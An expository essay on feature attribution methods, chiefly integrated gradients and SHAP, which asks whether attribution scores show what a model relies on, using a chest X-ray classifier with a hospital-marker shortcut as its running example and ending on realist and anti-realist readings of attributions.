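# When feature attributions are evidence of what a model relies on

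## How integrated gradients assigns credit to input features

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in that output. The parts, or features, can be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a medical record. Integrated gradients (IG), which three researchers at Google published in 2017, is among the best-known attribution methods for neural networks. Developers and auditors use its scores to find out what a model relies on, but there is dispute over whether the scores can show this.

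Suppose an auditor must decide whether to approve a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient, which shows up in a corner of the X-ray. If both the markers and the rate of pneumonia differ between hospitals, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell hospital systems apart and found that it had learned to detect the marker. The auditor needs to know whether the pneumonia classifier uses the marker too. Good accuracy on X-rays from the same hospitals would not settle the question, because the shortcut works there. Reading the weights is hopeless, since a network of the type that Zech and colleagues used has almost seven million of them.

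For a network $F$ and an X-ray $x$ with $n$ pixels, an attribution method returns $n$ scores, one per pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the usual interpretation: a large positive score means that the pixel strongly increased the output, a large negative score means that it strongly decreased it, and a score near zero means that it had no influence. The auditor adds up the scores over the marker and compares the sum with that of the lungs. If the marker's scores sum to 0.4 out of a total of 0.9, the classifier appears to rely on the marker.

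### The input gradient and saturation

Attributing a linear model's output to its input features is an old and fairly safe procedure. If $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, the products $w_ix_i$ add up to the output minus the constant $b$, and practitioners routinely inspect those products when a prediction looks wrong. A deep network has an input gradient for each pixel instead of a fixed coefficient. This gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when pixel $i$ changes very slightly and every other pixel stays the same. Very close to $x$, the network behaves almost like a linear model with these gradients as its coefficients. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this approximation was the basis for one of the early attribution methods for image classifiers. Computing the gradients takes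 little compute, because one backward pass through the network yields them for all pixels.

The weakness lies in "very close to". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, show it with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument when the argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $x$ for $x$ below 1 and stays at 1 from $x = 1$ onwards. The output rises from $f(0) = 0$ at the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the feature, to $f(2) = 1$ at the input $x = 2$. This whole rise must be due to $x$, because it is the only input. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0, and multiplying it by the feature's value still gives 0.

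Researchers call this saturation, and it occurs in real networks as well as toy functions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, a large image classifier, as an image goes step by step from the baseline to its full values. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes. In the X-ray case, a plainly visible marker could raise the output to such a plateau. Dimming the marker slightly would then barely change the output, so the input gradient would be near zero on the pixels that worry the auditor.

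### The formula

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Call the baseline $x'$; for images it is often an entirely black picture. The straight line from $x'$ to $x$ consists of the points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

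The integral is the average input gradient of feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input. Multiplying them gives the feature's score, just as multiplying average speed by hours gives miles. If the feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor is zero and so is the score. This is one of several ways the choice of baseline affects the result.

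In the saturation example $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, so the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The gradient of $f$ is 1 wherever $2\alpha$ is below 1, which is the first half of the line, and 0 on the second half. Hence

$$\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{IG} = (2 - 0)\cdot\tfrac12 = 1$$

This is the whole of the rise from 0 to 1, where the gradient at the input found nothing.

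The formula requires the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. It usually does, even for networks with the corners that ReLU produces, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a simple exception. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, every point on the line has $x_1 = x_2$, where the maximum has a corner and no gradient, so IG is undefined.

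### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps in the saturation example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the sum is $2\cdot\tfrac25 = 0.8$ instead of 1. Twenty-five steps give 0.96. For any odd number of steps $m$, the sum is $(m-1)/m$, so an error below 5% takes 21 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5% on real networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, whose output changes far less smoothly.

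A network needs more steps when its gradient changes faster along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error. With $m$ equal steps, the bound is $1/(2m)$ times the average absolute rate at which the gradient changes, so doubling the steps halves it. The paper proposes spacing the points unevenly to minimize the bound.

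Exact IG scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which can be found by running the network twice, so it is easy to check the computed scores against this total. If they miss it by a wide margin, the remedy is to raise $m$. A theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) supports this practice: for a smooth $F$, the amount by which the scores miss the total equals the error of the numerical integration along the path. But the theorem covers only the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel. If one pixel's score is too high by 0.3 and another's is too low by 0.3, the check still passes. An auditor who cares about one small patch of the film would do better to raise $m$ further and see whether the patch's own score changes.

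### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG chiefly from axioms, which are properties they thought any attribution method should have, because they could not find an empirical test they trusted. If blanking out the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output, those pixels may have mattered, or the output may have dropped because the altered image is unlike the training data. If the scores look odd, the cause may be the network or the method. Below, $A_i(x, x', F)$ is the score that a method gives feature $i$.

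**Completeness.** The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x')$$

For IG, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The output changes along the line from $x'$ to $x$ at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Completeness lets people read the scores as shares. For example, in a chemistry model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%.

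**Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$A_i(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A_i(x, x', F) + b\,A_i(x, x', G)$$

Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies the linearity axiom because gradients and integrals are both linear. When a hospital averages the outputs of two classifiers, the marker's score in the combined system is the average of its scores in the two classifiers.

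**Sensitivity.** This axiom has two parts. Part (a) concerns an input and a baseline that differ in feature $i$ alone. If their outputs differ, the feature must get a score other than zero:

$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{for all}\ j \neq i \ \text{ and }\ F(x) \neq F(x') \ \Rightarrow\ A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0$$

The plain input gradient breaks this rule in the saturation example. IG obeys it, since every other feature scores zero and completeness then assigns the entire difference to feature $i$. Part (b), which economists call the dummy axiom, covers a feature on which the function does not depend at all:

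$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = 0 \ \text{everywhere} \ \Rightarrow\ A_i(x, x', F) = 0$$

The contrapositive of part (b) is useful to an auditor. If a marker pixel's exact IG score is not zero, the network's output depends on that pixel somewhere on the line between the baseline and the film. This is certain but tells the auditor little, because a trained image network depends at least slightly on nearly every pixel. A score of zero doesn't show that the network ignores a pixel, because the pixel may match the baseline, or it may have raised the output along one part of the line and lowered it by the same amount along another.

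**Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however they are built:

$$F(z) = G(z)\ \text{for all}\ z \ \Rightarrow\ A_i(x, x', F) = A_i(x, x', G)$$

IG has this property because it uses only gradients of the function. Some rivals lack it, among them DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of small networks to show the failure:

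$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad G = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner expressions differ when $x_1$ is below 1, but neither is positive there, so the outer ReLU turns both into 0 and the two networks agree on every input. At the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, both rival methods gave the two networks different scores, whereas IG must give them the same scores. On the line from the baseline to the input, both functions equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$ and are active only on the second half, where the gradient is $(1, -1)$. The scores are therefore $3\cdot\tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $-1\cdot\tfrac12 = -0.5$, which add up to the output, 1. Because IG satisfies the axiom, its scores carry no information about how a network computes its output internally.

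### SHAP

The other widely used method that is both complete and linear is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. SHAP adds the features one at a time in some order, notes how much the expected output changes as each one joins, and averages over all possible orders:

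$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. Computing them exactly requires evaluating $2^n$ sets, so in practice software approximates them. The main difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the features outside $S$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output given the known features. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that this can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Their model of diabetes progression used three of ten variables, but the other seven still received scores, because the known value of one variable carries information about the rest. When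 they replaced the unknown features with fixed baseline values instead, those seven scored zero. Even with a fixed baseline, SHAP and IG can differ. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller of the two along the entire line from baseline to input. SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be added and gives each ½, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

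### Where the method came from and what its authors claimed

The mathematics of IG is much older than its use on neural networks. Economists who study cost sharing ask how to divide the cost of a joint project, such as a water system, among participants with different demands. Feature attribution is the same problem with the model in place of the cost function, features in place of participants, and scores in place of cost shares. IG corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, which charges participants according to the marginal cost of their demand as all demands grow together from zero.

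Sundararajan and colleagues cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing to claim that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together. They also claimed that, among path methods, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the first claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a pixel brightens, so scores can legitimately be negative. Once they can, a route that doubles back on itself satisfies the four axioms without being one of the methods that Friedman's theorem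 describes. A further axiom repairs the claim by requiring that no score be negative where the output never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Even with this axiom, averages over several paths remain admissible, including the Shapley average over feature orders. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

This does not change the properties IG has, but it weakens the suggestion that a reasonable person must accept IG's scores and no others. Even a sound uniqueness proof would not show that the axioms capture what an auditor wants to know. Wang and colleagues call the axioms necessary and desirable, but warn that they may not be enough to yield a meaningful explanation.

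The 2017 paper makes fairly modest claims for integrated gradients. It says the method takes a few calls to standard software, works on many kinds of network, has a strong theoretical justification and rules out artefacts of the method itself. It presents the method as a debugging tool and gives an example. In a second chemistry network, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This raised the suspicion of a flaw, and an inspection of the architecture confirmed that the network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so it could not tell such atoms apart. The paper also reports that a network for classifying questions took the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, but the only evidence it gives for this is the scores. Its conclusion acknowledges that the work does not address interactions between features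 or "the logic employed by the network".

The later paper *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* goes further, opening with the statement that IG helps users understand which features their network relies on. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are more guarded in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They distinguish attribution, which divides up a single prediction, from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature. They consider confusing the two a major source of misreading in high-stakes work.

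A small model of the X-ray case makes the difference concrete. Let $x_1$ stand for a shadow on the lung and $x_2$ for the marker, each 0 when absent and 1 when present, and let the classifier be

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

A film shows both the shadow and the marker, and the baseline shows neither. Along the line from the baseline to the film, the output climbs to 1 by the halfway point and stays there, with both gradients equal to 1 during the climb. IG gives the shadow ½ and the marker ½, which add up to 1 as completeness requires. Erasing the marker from the film leaves the output unchanged, since $F(1, 0) = 1$, so this patient's diagnosis did not depend on the marker. But a healthy patient with the same marker also gets $F(0, 1) = 1$, and the classifier reports pneumonia. The ½ is exactly the marker's share of the rise in output along that one line. Whether it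 also measures the classifier's reliance on the marker depends on what relying on a feature means, which the formula does not define.

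## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Someone who says that a classifier relies on the marker may mean that the output would move if the marker were slightly fainter, or that it would change if someone erased the marker. They may also mean that the marker accounts for part of the output's rise from a baseline, that accuracy over many patients depends on it, or that some step of the network's computation reads it. These claims can come apart, even for two very small functions:

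$$\mathrm{AND}(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2, \qquad \mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be the marker and $x_2$ a shadow on the lung. When the features are 0 or 1, AND equals 1 only if both are present, and OR equals 1 if at least one is. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline, $(0,0)$, to 1 at the film, $(1,1)$. The table gives the reliance on $x_1$ in four senses.

| Sense of reliance | Calculation for $x_1$ | AND | OR |
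|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | Input gradient at $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual dependence | Drop in output when $x_1$ alone goes to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution relative to a baseline | IG score from $(0,0)$ | ½ | ½ |
| Average reliance over a population | Rise in mean squared error when films exchange their values of $x_1$ | ¼ | ¼ |

Use by an internal mechanism is missing from the table because the formulas do not settle it.

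### Sensitivity, counterfactual dependence and contribution

Local sensitivity and counterfactual dependence agree here, but not in the saturation example, where the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 although setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Counterfactual dependence is always relative to a specified change in the input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the importance of a part $S$ of the input as $f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$, where $x \setminus S$ is the input with that part altered by a preset rule. An auditor could paint the marker black, fill the area with the surrounding grey or paste in another hospital's marker, and the measured importance may differ among the three.

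*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) connects such tests with the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. On this theory, an explanation names variables that brought about the outcome with their actual values and would have brought about a different one with some other values. Watson imagines a patient whom a model has unexpectedly diagnosed with a rare disease. If lowering only the heart rate in the patient's record removes the diagnosis, then the heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction. An auditor can run the model on both versions of the record if the model is deterministic, no longer training and open to queries. A drug trial doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

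Whether a model relies on a feature also depends on what stays fixed. Removing either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone leaves OR at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An auditor who erased the marker and the shadow one at a time would conclude that the diagnosis depended on neither.

IG gives the same scores to both functions because it averages. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from the baseline to the film, the gradient for $x_1$ is $\alpha$ in AND and $1 - \alpha$ in OR, and

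$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

In AND the gradient rises from 0 to 1, and in OR it falls from 1 to 0. Averaging discards this order, although the effect of a small change to the actual film depends on the gradient at the end of the line. Since $x_2$ plays the same role as $x_1$, the scores are (½, ½) for both functions. SHAP with the same fixed baseline gives the same scores, because the feature added last gets all the credit in AND and the feature added first gets it in OR. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike has to split the total of 1 equally.

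A score of ½ on the marker is therefore compatible with the diagnosis either changing or staying the same when the marker is erased, so the score does not predict what happens when one of the features is removed. Theorems about complete and linear methods make this point general.

### Average reliance over a population

An auditor who has to approve a classifier cares about thousands of films, and statisticians usually define reliance at that level. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the model reliance of $f$ on a feature as a ratio of two expected losses:

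$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio of two average errors. The denominator is the model's average error on ordinary data. The numerator is its average error when each case keeps its outcome and other features but takes the feature of interest from another case drawn at random. This preserves the feature's overall distribution but removes its information about the outcome. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. Fisher and colleagues estimate the numerator from all pairs of cases. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, shuffles the feature's column once instead.

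If the correct label is the function's own output, AND and OR make no errors and the ratio of the losses is undefined, so the table uses the difference between them, which Fisher and colleagues allow as an alternative. When all four combinations of features are equally common, an exchange alters $x_1$ half the time. The alteration changes the output of AND only when $x_2 = 1$ and of OR only when $x_2 = 0$, each of which is true half the time, so the error rises by ¼ for both. If each feature is instead present in 90% of films, independently of the other, the exchange alters $x_1$ in 18% of cases, and the error rises by 0.162 for AND and by 0.018 for OR. AND then relies on $x_1$ nine times as much as OR does, although neither function has changed.

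If every film in the test set carried a marker, swapping markers between films would change nothing, so AND's average reliance on the marker would be zero, even though erasing the marker would reverse every positive diagnosis. An auditor therefore needs a population in which the suspect feature varies.

Exchanging values can also create cases that never occur. Watson recounts Hooker and Mentch's objection that shuffling pregnancy status in medical records produces pregnant men. A model may do badly on these records because it saw nothing similar in training, and pregnancy then looks important even if it carries no information about the outcome. The drop in accuracy is real, but it comes from records the model would never receive in practice.

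Another common procedure is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. Fisher and colleagues point out that this involves two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature. A network retrained on films without markers might be just as accurate because it found some other sign of the hospital.

Equally accurate models can rely on a feature to different degrees. If two columns of a medical record are copies of each other, one model may use only the first and another only the second. To measure how much any good model needs a feature, Fisher and colleagues collect all models of a chosen class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. They call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance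 within the set. For a duplicated column, the range begins at 1 or lower because a good model can ignore that column. Analysts can drop a feature with little loss of accuracy if the highest value in its range is low, but if the lowest value is high, every good model in the class needs the feature.

They applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They fitted a flexible class of models to predict the scores and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) argues that importance measures computed over Rashomon sets are also unstable when the data change slightly. Someone with access to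 the actual network can test it directly. The range for a whole class then mainly shows whether another network could perform equally well without relying on the marker.

### Use by an internal mechanism

Every calculation so far depends only on which outputs go with which inputs. Consider two programs for OR. The first always evaluates $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The second reads $x_1$ first, returns 1 immediately if $x_1 = 1$, and otherwise evaluates the formula. They agree on every input, since the formula gives 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. But on the film $(1,1)$, the first program reads both features, while the second returns without reading $x_2$, the shadow on the lung.

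In this sense of "use", the two programs differ on that film, but the table can't show the difference. IG gives (½, ½) for both because of implementation invariance. Finding the difference requires looking inside the programs, for example by changing an intermediate value and rerunning the rest of the computation. The difference matters to an engineer who plans to edit or retrain part of the network, but not to a doctor who wants to know how the output responds to changed films.

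### A feature that the model needs but that says nothing alone

It is tempting to assume that a feature on which an accurate model relies must carry information about the target, in whichever of these senses the model relies on it. Suppressor variables are a counterexample. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, where XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence, describe a target $z$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a noise term $\eta$ that is independent of it, and the features

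$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the noise and recovers $z$ perfectly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with variance 9. Someone who knows only $x_2$ can guess $z$ correctly 50% of the time at best. Knowing only $x_1$ raises this to about 63%, and knowing both raises it to 100%. Exchanging $x_2$ between cases raises the mean squared error from 0 to 18, nearly as much as exchanging $x_1$, which raises it to 20. When $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. Setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output to 4, and IG with baseline $(0,0)$ gives the scores $(4, -3)$. Whether measured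 by exchanging values, setting $x_2$ to 0 or IG, the model relies heavily on $x_2$.

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores of many methods for a more general version of the problem, in which the two features share only part of their noise. Gradients, IG, permutation importance and two common versions of SHAP all gave $x_2$ a nonzero score whenever the noise was correlated. So did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input. Ranking the features does not help, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. A few methods gave $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, and in the example above $x_2$ has no covariance with $z$.

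Haufe and colleagues consider the credit to $x_2$ a serious failing. They require a method to have their "statistical association property", meaning that a feature may receive a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already called such an association a prerequisite for importance. They are concerned with how people use the scores. A doctor who sees age highlighted may take it for a risk factor, or may reject a correct model because age should not matter. A common check on attributions is to remove the high-scoring features and see whether accuracy falls. This would not expose the problem, because accuracy does fall without $x_2$.

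However, the requirement rules out features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin alone is independent of the target, so neither could count as important, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise argues that looking at features one at a time is insufficient, though it treats suppression as a statistical effect of conditioning on other variables. Like the coins, the suppressor $x_2$ is uninformative about $z$ on its own but highly informative once $x_1$ is known. Removing it because it has no association with $z$ would turn a perfect classifier into one that is wrong more than a third of the time.

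### True to the model or true to the data

A similar dispute arose over what values SHAP should substitute for the unknown features. Conditional SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, draws them from cases with similar values for the known features. Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the known features, which breaks the correlations between features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree in general only when the features are independent.

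Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version has its uses. Using a model that predicts death within five years, they confirmed that the conditional version can credit a feature the model does not use, as in the diabetes example above.

Chen and colleagues then compared the interventional and conditional versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set the top ones to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change in output when a feature moves to its average. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking found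 more of the right genes, because the model used only a few from each group of correlated genes. Training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes worked about as well and took seconds, while computing the conditional scores took hours.

According to Watson, Janzing and colleagues hold that ignoring the correlations is right because the model does not represent how its inputs depend on each other, and that the proposed improvements to SHAP rest on a conceptual mistake. Watson thinks the dispute is "dissolved (rather than resolved)" once people say what they want explained. On this view, a measure that ignores the correlations is the right choice for investigating whether an algorithm discriminates, and a conditional measure is the right choice for learning about the disease.

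That settles the dispute over SHAP, but not quite the one over suppressors. Conditional SHAP, the version that stays within the data distribution, still credits $x_2$. In the example with input $(4, 3)$, the expected output is about 0.42 once $x_1$ is known and 1 once both are known, and the scores are about 0.71 for $x_1$ and 0.29 for $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues ask for a separate property, an association between each scored feature and the target.

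If an auditor asks whether the network uses an input, the credit to $x_2$ is correct. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses. But they also raise a harder problem about the word "use", which is that two counterfactual changes to $x_2$ can give different answers. If the noise rises by 2 in the world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by 2 and the output stays the same. If someone edits the file and raises only $x_2$ by 2, the output falls by 2.

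The difference matters in audits for discrimination. Suppose a hiring model puts a large weight on sex. It may be marking women down, or it may be correcting for a difference between men's and women's test scores that is unrelated to job performance. An attribution alone cannot distinguish these cases. A regulator would have to ask how the model's output changes when sex changes together with everything that depends on it, which requires knowing how the features affect each other.

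The marker on the X-ray is a confounded feature, not a suppressor, because it carries information about the disease as long as the mix of hospitals stays the same. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature salience* that the two kinds of feature call for different responses, since a confounded feature can ruin predictions at a new site whereas a suppressor often improves them. Their experiments also suggest that attribution scores on images depend more on how visually salient a feature is than on whether it is confounded or a suppressor. If an audit finds that a network relies on a feature, the next step is to find out how that feature relates to the disease in the data.

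### From the model to the world

Even a feature that predicts the target may have a different effect in the world from its effect in the model. Watson describes a network that predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It gave patients with a history of asthma a low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved many of them. The network was accurate, and an attribution that showed asthma lowering the predicted risk would have been faithful to it, but it would have been wrong to conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia.

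*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a general argument about this kind of mistake. Scientists often train a model to predict a phenomenon, compute an attribution and read it as an account of how the phenomenon works. They check whether the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and whether the attribution is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes or mechanisms behind the outcomes, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model reaches its predictions the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

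DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Attribution maps highlighted the markers that show left and right, among other regions. Swapping these markers between positive and negative films changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as diseased lung tissue, so the researchers needed to know about radiology and where the films came from to distinguish shortcuts from signs of disease.

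A shortcut that works everywhere is harder to catch. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table in every hospital available for testing. A network that relies on posture and a network that relies on the lungs would make the same predictions on all available films, and more films of the same sort would not distinguish them. A film of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but researchers would have to create it by editing or find a ward where staff position everyone alike. A faithful attribution is useful here because it would highlight posture for one network and the lungs for the other. This may be all an auditor needs, since they want to know what the network relies on and already know that posture is not part of the disease. It may not be enough for a scientist who is still trying to find out what the disease consists of and so doesn't know which features are part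 of it.

Oh and Jin then imagine a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no spurious feature. Such a model could still compute its outputs by steps unlike those in nature, just as the two programs for OR reach the same results differently. A scientist whose model had the right internal structure would hold a true belief only by luck, because a model with the wrong structure would have passed the same checks.

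Building causal knowledge into a model can restrict it to mechanisms of the right kind, and Oh and Jin accept that explanations of such a model may describe the world. But they observe that the knowledge then comes from the model's designers, and that the steps it leaves open can still differ from those in nature. This seems right, though it is a less serious problem for the method than it may appear, because scientists rarely work without background theory. Oh and Jin themselves allow that an attribution can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon, provided that prior theory, evidence from better understood systems or a new experiment supports taking it seriously. The ranking of genes by Chen and colleagues is an example, since its purpose was to choose genes for further testing.

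## Realist and anti-realist readings of an attribution

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a theory's success is evidence for. Physicists explain the tracks in a particle detector by positing electrons, which nobody can see, and their predictions come out right. Scientific realists take such success as good reason to believe that the theory is at least approximately true, including what it claims about electrons. Bas van Fraassen disagreed in *The Scientific Image* (1980). His position, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims at empirical adequacy, which a theory has if everything it implies about observable things is correct. On this view, a physicist who accepts the theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to working with it, but can remain undecided whether electrons exist.

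Both positions apply to attributions. Suppose again that the IG scores over the marker sum to 0.4 out of a total of 0.9. On a realist reading, there is a fact about how much the classifier relies on the marker, and a good score describes it at least approximately. An auditor who trusts the score may conclude that the classifier relies on the marker, and may infer from this, for example, that diagnoses will get worse at a hospital with different markers.

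This reading is only as definite as the fact the attribution is taken to report. If that fact is the marker's share of the rise in output along the line from the baseline, an exactly computed IG score cannot be wrong, because the formula defines that share. The score can easily be wrong if the fact is counterfactual dependence, since the same score of ½ went with a drop in output of 1 for AND and no drop for OR.

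On an anti-realist reading, the score is a tool for organising and predicting the classifier's behaviour. A good score helps people correctly predict the outputs for altered films, and it is better still if it takes little compute and is easy to use. An auditor may infer only what the method's record supports. If erasing the marker lowered the output on 90 of the last 100 films where the marker scored this high, the auditor can expect erasing it to lower the output on the next such film. This inference does not require the network to contain a quantity called reliance.

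The anti-realist standard is not a lenient one. A heat map that supports no correct prediction fails it, however plausible the picture looks.

Realists and anti-realists also respond differently when methods disagree. Suppose IG gives the marker 0.4 and SHAP gives it 0.1. A realist who thinks both methods measure the same fact must say at least one is wrong. An anti-realist can keep using both, provided each predicts well for its own purpose.

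### A classification of methods

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to sort the methods themselves into realist and anti-realist ones. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examined the papers that introduced well-known methods. They asked whether each paper treats the explanation of an output as something that exists independently of the people who want it, and how people are supposed to come to know it. For four methods that all work backwards from the output to the input, they reached these answers:

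| Method | Does an explanation exist? | How do people know it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Yes | By calculating it with the chain rule | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image | Yes | By checking whether the regions contain the object | Contemporary realist |
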